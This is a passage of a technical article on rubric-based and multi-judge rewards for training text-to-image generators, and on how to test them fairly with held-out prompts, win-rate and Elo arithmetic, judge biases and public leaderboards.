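The rubrics also worked as a training reward. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on them raised its score on short UniGenBench++ prompts from 61.0 to 62.7, while training on HPSv3 lowered it to 58.8. One prompt asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator trained on HPSv3 added a person, and HPSv3 gave the picture a high score. In a test with 30 people and 20 prompts, participants chose among four pictures and picked the rubric-trained generator's 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected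 by chance. This is good evidence that a small, readable reward can improve a generator, although the human test used only 20 prompts.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses comparisons instead of scores. A multimodal model writes five possible rubrics for each human choice, and a separate step checks whether each rubric reproduces that choice. The method rewrites or discards those that fail, then merges the rest into a single rubric. During training, the generator makes two pictures, and a judge uses the rubric to pick the better one. The better picture gets a fixed positive reward and the other a fixed negative one, regardless of how much better it is.

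The rubrics made several judges 1.7 to 6.3 points more accurate. Rubrics based on human choices also reduced the effect of which picture was shown first from 30–35 points to about 9–10, but those the model wrote without examples reduced it only to 28–32. So the human examples seem to matter, even if only a few are needed. Training FLUX.1 [dev] this way raised its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.80. GenEval checks whether pictures contain the right objects, so the higher score doesn't show that they became more attractive.

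A preference model may still be the better choice for rewarding beauty. When *Arena-T2I Hard* replaced PickScore with a checklist of aesthetic questions, the result was slightly worse and the reward took about ten times as much computation.

### A separate target for every prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, put forward a different explanation of why combined rewards fail. They start from a loss that many methods use:

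loss = C − weighted sum of the judges' scores

C is the same target for every prompt, but the highest score an acceptable picture can get varies between prompts. The best acceptable picture of an empty room may score well below the best one of a firework display. Once the generator reaches the highest acceptable score for the room, only unacceptable pictures can score higher, and training keeps pushing the generator towards them.

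Much of the team's proof follows from the definitions. They define the ceiling as the highest score of any acceptable picture, so any picture that scores above it must be unacceptable. The problem is that nothing in this loss stops training. C doesn't cause this, because it is a constant and changing it has no effect on the gradient.

Their method gives each prompt its own stopping point. Before training, the generator makes 50 pictures for every prompt, and CLIP, HPS, and the team's own ICT and HP models score each one. A picture is dropped if another scores at least as high on all four models and higher on at least one. The remaining pictures form the Pareto front. With only two models, pictures scoring (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8) would both be on it, because each has one higher score.

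Training then moves new pictures towards the front. Optimal transport matches each picture to a target so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. Suppose two new pictures have scores of (0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5). Moving the first to (0.9, 0.5) and the second to (0.6, 0.8) gives a total of 0.20 + 0.13 = 0.33. Swapping the targets would give 0.51, so optimal transport uses the first pairing. The pictures therefore move towards different good combinations of scores, rather than all towards the same one.

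The team also blames weak judges, so every 100 steps GPT-4o compares new pictures with examples of the flaws each judge tends to cause. Optimising for HPS, for instance, produces oversaturated colours and vertical stripes. GPT-4o found these signs at step 200, so the program removed HPS from the reward and went back to step 100. It removed CLIP at step 600, leaving ICT and HP. From step 800, training used the best new pictures as targets instead of the stored ones.

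Removing a judge is a stronger measure than Arena's veto, which affects only a single picture, but it also needs examples of earlier failures. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases. Simple statistics did much worse. Average scores looked normal when HPS began to cause damage, and the KL divergence jumped for all four judges at once, so it couldn't show which one was responsible.

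Ten people compared the results on 300 prompts. They preferred the new method's pictures to those of the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, 76.3% of the time. Against a weighted sum of the four judges, the figure was 79.6%, and against an average of four LoRAs, each trained on one judge, it was 74.2%. The last result is consistent with Arena's success with averaging, because Arena mixed two LoRAs that were each trained on a balanced reward, whereas this average included LoRAs trained only on HPS or only on CLIP.

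It is less clear that prompt-specific targets caused the improvement. On one measure, the share of pictures that beat the base model on both ICT and HP, the full method reached 48.0% and the best weighted sum 29.5%. Prompt-specific targets without optimal transport or the removal of weak judges reached only 29.8%. Training on HP alone reached 36.2%, and it was also the strongest rival in the human test, where people preferred the full method to it 61.3% of the time. As with PickScore in *Arena-T2I Hard*, a single good judge did better than a sum that included weak ones.

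## Testing whether the pictures have improved

Training can raise almost any score, so a developer who wants to know whether the pictures have improved needs evidence that was not used in training. Cheap automatic checks can rule out bad versions early, so that people can spend their time judging the one or two versions that pass.

### A test procedure

1. **Hold back prompts.** Before training, set aside two groups of prompts. Use one to choose between checkpoints, and use the other only once, for the final result. Choosing the best checkpoint inflates its result on the first group.
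2. **Keep the settings equal.** Give both generators the same prompts, number of steps and prompt rewriting. Ban and colleagues had Gemini expand every prompt for the base model as well as the trained one, but showed the evaluator the user's original words.
3. **Leave out the training judge.** Its score shows only that training is running. The same applies to any judge that filtered the training pictures, as the LAION predictor and CLIP did for ArtAug.
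4. **Add judges from another family.** Models from one company may share blind spots. In the Arena study, Gemini models wrote the training checklists and another Gemini model was the main evaluator, so GPT-5.4's results are the more independent ones.
5. **Measure variety.** Make about 20 pictures for each of several prompts, with different starting noises, and compare their variety with the base model's. A comparison of single pictures can't show that a generator always draws the same face.
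6. **Ask for plain, ugly and sad pictures, and report these results separately.** Suppose such prompts make up a twentieth of the test. A generator that loses on all of them but wins 60% of the other comparisons still has an overall win rate of 57%.
7. **Finish with a blind comparison by people.** Hide the generators' names, randomise which picture appears on the left, allow ties, and fix the question and the number of votes in advance. Position matters for people too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in some of its non-image comparisons favoured the model on the left.

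### The arithmetic of a win rate

In ArtAug's blind test, the improved generator won 45.93% of the votes and the base model 39.18%. Leaving out the ties gives

win rate = 45.93 / (45.93 + 39.18) = 54.0%

Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 53.4%. The choice of method matters more when ties are common. With 20% wins, 10% losses and 70% ties, the win rate is 67% if ties are excluded and 55% if they count as half a win.

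Duan and colleagues don't give the number of votes, so suppose that 400 were decided. The usual 95% margin of error for a win rate p and n decided votes is

margin = 1.96·√( p·(1 − p)/n )

If the new pictures win 54% of 400 decided votes, the 95% margin of error is 1.96·√(0.54 × 0.46/400), or about 4.9 percentage points. The true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49.1% to 58.9%, which includes 50%, so the result could be chance. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 600 decided votes, and halving it would take four times as many votes as the original 400.

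The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. But someone who likes soft light will probably vote for it every time. If each person casts m votes and ρ is the correlation between votes by the same person, the margin grows by a factor of

√( 1 + (m − 1)·ρ )

For 20 people casting 20 votes each, even a correlation of 0.05 between votes by the same person raises the margin of error from 4.9 to 6.8 points. A developer therefore learns more from the same number of votes when more people cast them. For the same reason, the votes should cover many prompts.

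### Elo ratings

Public leaderboards usually report ratings on the Elo scale instead of win rates. A lead of D points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The 69-point Elo gain of Arena's FLUX.2 [dev] corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−69/400)), or 59.8%. A 100-point lead corresponds to 64%, and a 200-point lead to 76%. The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale, with one Bradley–Terry point equal to about 174 Elo points.

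The original Elo system updates the ratings after every comparison:

new rating = old rating + K·(result − expected result)

With K = 64, the value in Mannering and colleagues' simulation, the winner of a comparison between two equally rated generators gains 64 × (1 − 0.5) = 32 points. Recent results therefore count for more than old ones, and the order of the votes affects the ranking. A leaderboard can avoid this by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all its votes at once, as Arena does for several of its leaderboards.

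A difference between two ratings is less certain than either rating alone. The margin of error was 14 points for the base model's rating and 13 for the trained version's. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(14² + 13²), or about 19 points. The measured lead was 69 points, so the true lead could be anywhere from 50 to 88, which corresponds to a win rate of 57% to 62% for the trained version. This is clearly an improvement, though a user would still prefer the old picture in about two comparisons out of five.

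### How well automatic judges agree with people

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,000 pairs of pictures from recent generators. To choose the pairs, the team had nine multimodal models compare each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped those on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The team removed ties, near-ties and pairs with widely differing ratings, which left about half.

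The table shows how often the five best judges picked the same picture as people did, in per cent.

| Judge | All pairs | Pictures from different generators | Pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 79.7 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 75.6 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 73.4 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 71.4 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 71.0 | 59.1 |

The last column is probably the best guide to testing a trained generator, because the generator's pictures usually resemble the base model's. The preference models did worse than all five judges. HPSv3 reached 60.2%, PickScore 58.6% and ImageReward 54.0%. GPT-4o, which rated the pictures in Hong and colleagues' study of reward hacking, reached 60.3%. Hu and colleagues consider it no longer suitable for evaluating the best current models.

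The annotators agreed with each other on 95.3% of the pairs, but only after the team had removed the disputed ones. The filtering also removed the pairs that judges found easy. The gap between people and judges would therefore be smaller on an ordinary set of pictures.

Progress since then has been modest in published tests. *RubricRM* (2026) reports the same 74.4% for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Think Before You Score* (2026) describes a judge with 9 billion parameters that beats GPT-4.1 on these pairs, which is useful for developers who can't send every picture to an online service. In Hu and colleagues' test, asking the same judge nine times and taking the majority verdict added only about one point for the GPT and Gemini models and nothing for Qwen3-VL, presumably because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

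A judge with 74% accuracy can still give a useful result if its mistakes are random. Suppose people prefer the trained generator in 60% of comparisons. The judge's result would be 0.74 × 0.6 + 0.26 × 0.4, or 55%, which is too low but still above 50%.

Biased mistakes are more dangerous, and over-optimisation makes them likely. Suppose people prefer the trained generator only 45% of the time, but its colours are more vivid and the judge is biased towards vivid colours. The judge might be wrong on 10% of the pairs that the trained generator should win and on 40% of those it should lose. The measured win rate would then be 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4, or 62.5%, even though the judge's overall accuracy is 73.5%.

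### Where the judges fail

Some models that judge images choose partly by position. *TASTE* (2026) tested six open models against professional designers' choices between AI-generated graphic designs. When the researchers swapped the two pictures, 44% to 87% of verdicts stayed with the same position, depending on the model. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the figure was 77.5%, and it agreed with the designers on 63% of the remaining pairs. If the verdicts that stayed with the position were right half the time, its overall accuracy would be about 53%, which matches the reported figure. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B was less sensitive to position but hardly more accurate, at 53.6%, so position was not its only problem.

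Newer or larger models don't always have this position bias. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a judge with 4 billion parameters chose the first of several candidate pictures in 48.8% of calls and barely did better than random choice. An 8-billion-parameter judge from the same family showed almost no position bias. The smaller judge's verdicts were more reliable when they stayed the same after the pictures were reordered. They were no more reliable when a weaker judge with the same bias agreed with them.

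When a verdict changed with the order of the pictures, Ban and colleagues counted it as half a win. This removes the advantage of either position, but it also pulls the result towards 50%. If 40% of the verdicts change with the order and the trained generator wins 70% of the rest, its reported win rate is 62% (half of 40% plus 70% of 60%).

Model judges also tend to report differences where people see none. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three multimodal models judged which of two pictures expressed a cultural value more strongly. A majority of people called the pictures about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, but a majority of the models did so in only 5. The models agreed with each other 74% of the time, compared with 54% for the people. But even the best model agreed only weakly with the human majority (kappa of 0.30), so the models may agree with each other because they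 share a bias. The same tendency to report differences could make a trivial change in a generator look like an improvement, although this study didn't test judgements of beauty.

**Visible defects.** *ImagenWorld* (2026) compared a multimodal judge's ratings with people's on four criteria. The judge's ratings tracked people's well on appearance and fit to the prompt, but the judge was too lenient about unreadable text, misaligned layouts and glitches at the edges of objects. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that many judges overlook malformed objects. People should check for these faults even if the rest of the evaluation is automatic.

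Judges do better on narrow questions. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) uses yes/no questions about the output to test generators that combine several reference pictures. On 5,924 of these questions, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Doubao 1.8 each agreed with the majority of five annotators about 85% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with MMRB2's 74.4%, because a judge that always answers "yes" can do well if most of the correct answers are "yes". But it supports using judges to check content and leaving the choice of the better-looking picture to people.

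### When two judges disagree

The Arena study shows how much a win rate can depend on the evaluator. For the FLUX.2 [dev] version trained only on Arena's preference model, the 95% interval for the win rate was 48.0% to 53.3% with Gemini and 39.4% to 44.1% with GPT-5.4. The version trained only on PickScore, however, had a higher win rate with GPT-5.4 than with Gemini.

A developer who used only Gemini would choose Arena's preference model as the better reward, while one who used only GPT-5.4 would choose PickScore. Testing more prompts wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the intervals are already narrow and don't overlap. They reflect only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of prompts, not an evaluator's bias. When two good judges disagree this clearly, it is sensible to treat the automatic test as inconclusive. A few hundred human votes would be more informative than a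 third automatic judge.

### What people's votes leave out

Votes are the most direct evidence of what people like, but they usually record a first impression. Bright colours, sharp detail and an attractive face are visible at once, while a sixth finger or a repetitive style may take longer to notice. In a survey by Mannering and colleagues, participants who spent more time tended to be less influenced by attractiveness, although the relationship wasn't statistically significant. In a slower test, researchers could ask people which picture they would print or publish, or show them six pictures from each generator at once so that repetition becomes visible.

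Voters may also want different things than the eventual users do. Arena analysed more than 4 million prompts from its image leaderboard and classed about 43% as photorealistic or cinematic. Rankings differ considerably by category. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall but 6th for portraits, while FLUX.2 [dev] did well on art, commercial design and text but was weaker on portraits. Someone who illustrates children's books would do better to check the rankings in the category closest to their work, or to run a small test with their own prompts.

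Some votes mean very little because the prompt doesn't describe a picture. Arena found users asking its image generators for CVs and videos, and removed about 15% of prompts as unsuitable. The strongest generators' ratings then rose and the weakest ones' fell, because votes on unsuitable prompts are close to random and bring the ratings closer together.

### Public leaderboards as targets

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, calls leaderboard rankings the "de facto gold standard" for comparing generators. Companies also treat them as the standard. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (August 2026) put the ranking in its headline and reported a gain of 79 points over the previous version, equivalent to a win rate of about 61% against it.

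Some companies also run leaderboards that include their own products. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) introduced AI Arena, on which Alibaba's generator ranked third. This is a conflict of interest, though at least one of Alibaba's choices put its own model at a disadvantage. The company left out prompts for Chinese text because most competitors couldn't render it reliably.

The most detailed criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), concerns Arena's leaderboard for language models. It argues that companies could test several private versions and publish only the best result, and it counted 27 private versions from one company. If 27 equally good versions each had a margin of error of 14 points, chance alone would make the highest rating about 14 points too high on average.

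Arena, then called LMArena, rejected the study's conclusions. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* states that every company may test several versions, and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. This is a good answer to the problem of luck, provided the new votes replace or greatly outnumber the ones used for selection. It doesn't address the problem that a company may choose the version that best suits Arena's voters. On that point, The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". That is reasonable if those people resemble the model's users and their votes reflect what they want in the longer term, but votes based on first impressions can't show whether either is true.

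Arena has also had to deal with a model tuned for its voters. In April 2025, its operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it had submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten their policies. Arena's rules, as updated in April 2026, require a company to confirm in writing that the version it tests is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ (Arena, 2026).

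Other changes affect the image leaderboard directly. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, and in January 2026 it began removing duplicate votes on pictures. In May, two weeks after adding OpenAI's gpt-image-2, it updated that model's score to reflect Arena's full user base. Even so, votes on pictures aren't completely blind, because generators often have a recognisable style, as *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (Naseh, Suri and colleagues, 2025) found.

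These measures make the rankings more trustworthy, but they can't stop companies from training their generators to rank well. A high rank is good evidence that Arena's voters like a generator's pictures, but weaker evidence of how varied the pictures are, how well the generator handles unusual requests, or how its pictures will look to someone who sees hundreds of them.

### Checking someone else's claim

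- Did any judge in the results also train the generator, filter its training pictures or choose the checkpoint?
- Did the base model run with its normal settings and the same prompt rewriting?
- How many people voted, on how many prompts, and how did the authors count ties? A 54% win rate needs at least 600 decided votes to rule out chance.
- Did judges from different companies reach the same conclusion with the pictures in both orders?
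- Did anyone check for malformed objects, loss of variety and failures on prompts for plain, ugly or sad pictures?
- If the evidence is a leaderboard rating, what is the margin of error, is the score still preliminary, and is the tested version the one that people can use?
- Do the prompts and voters resemble the work you want the generator to do?
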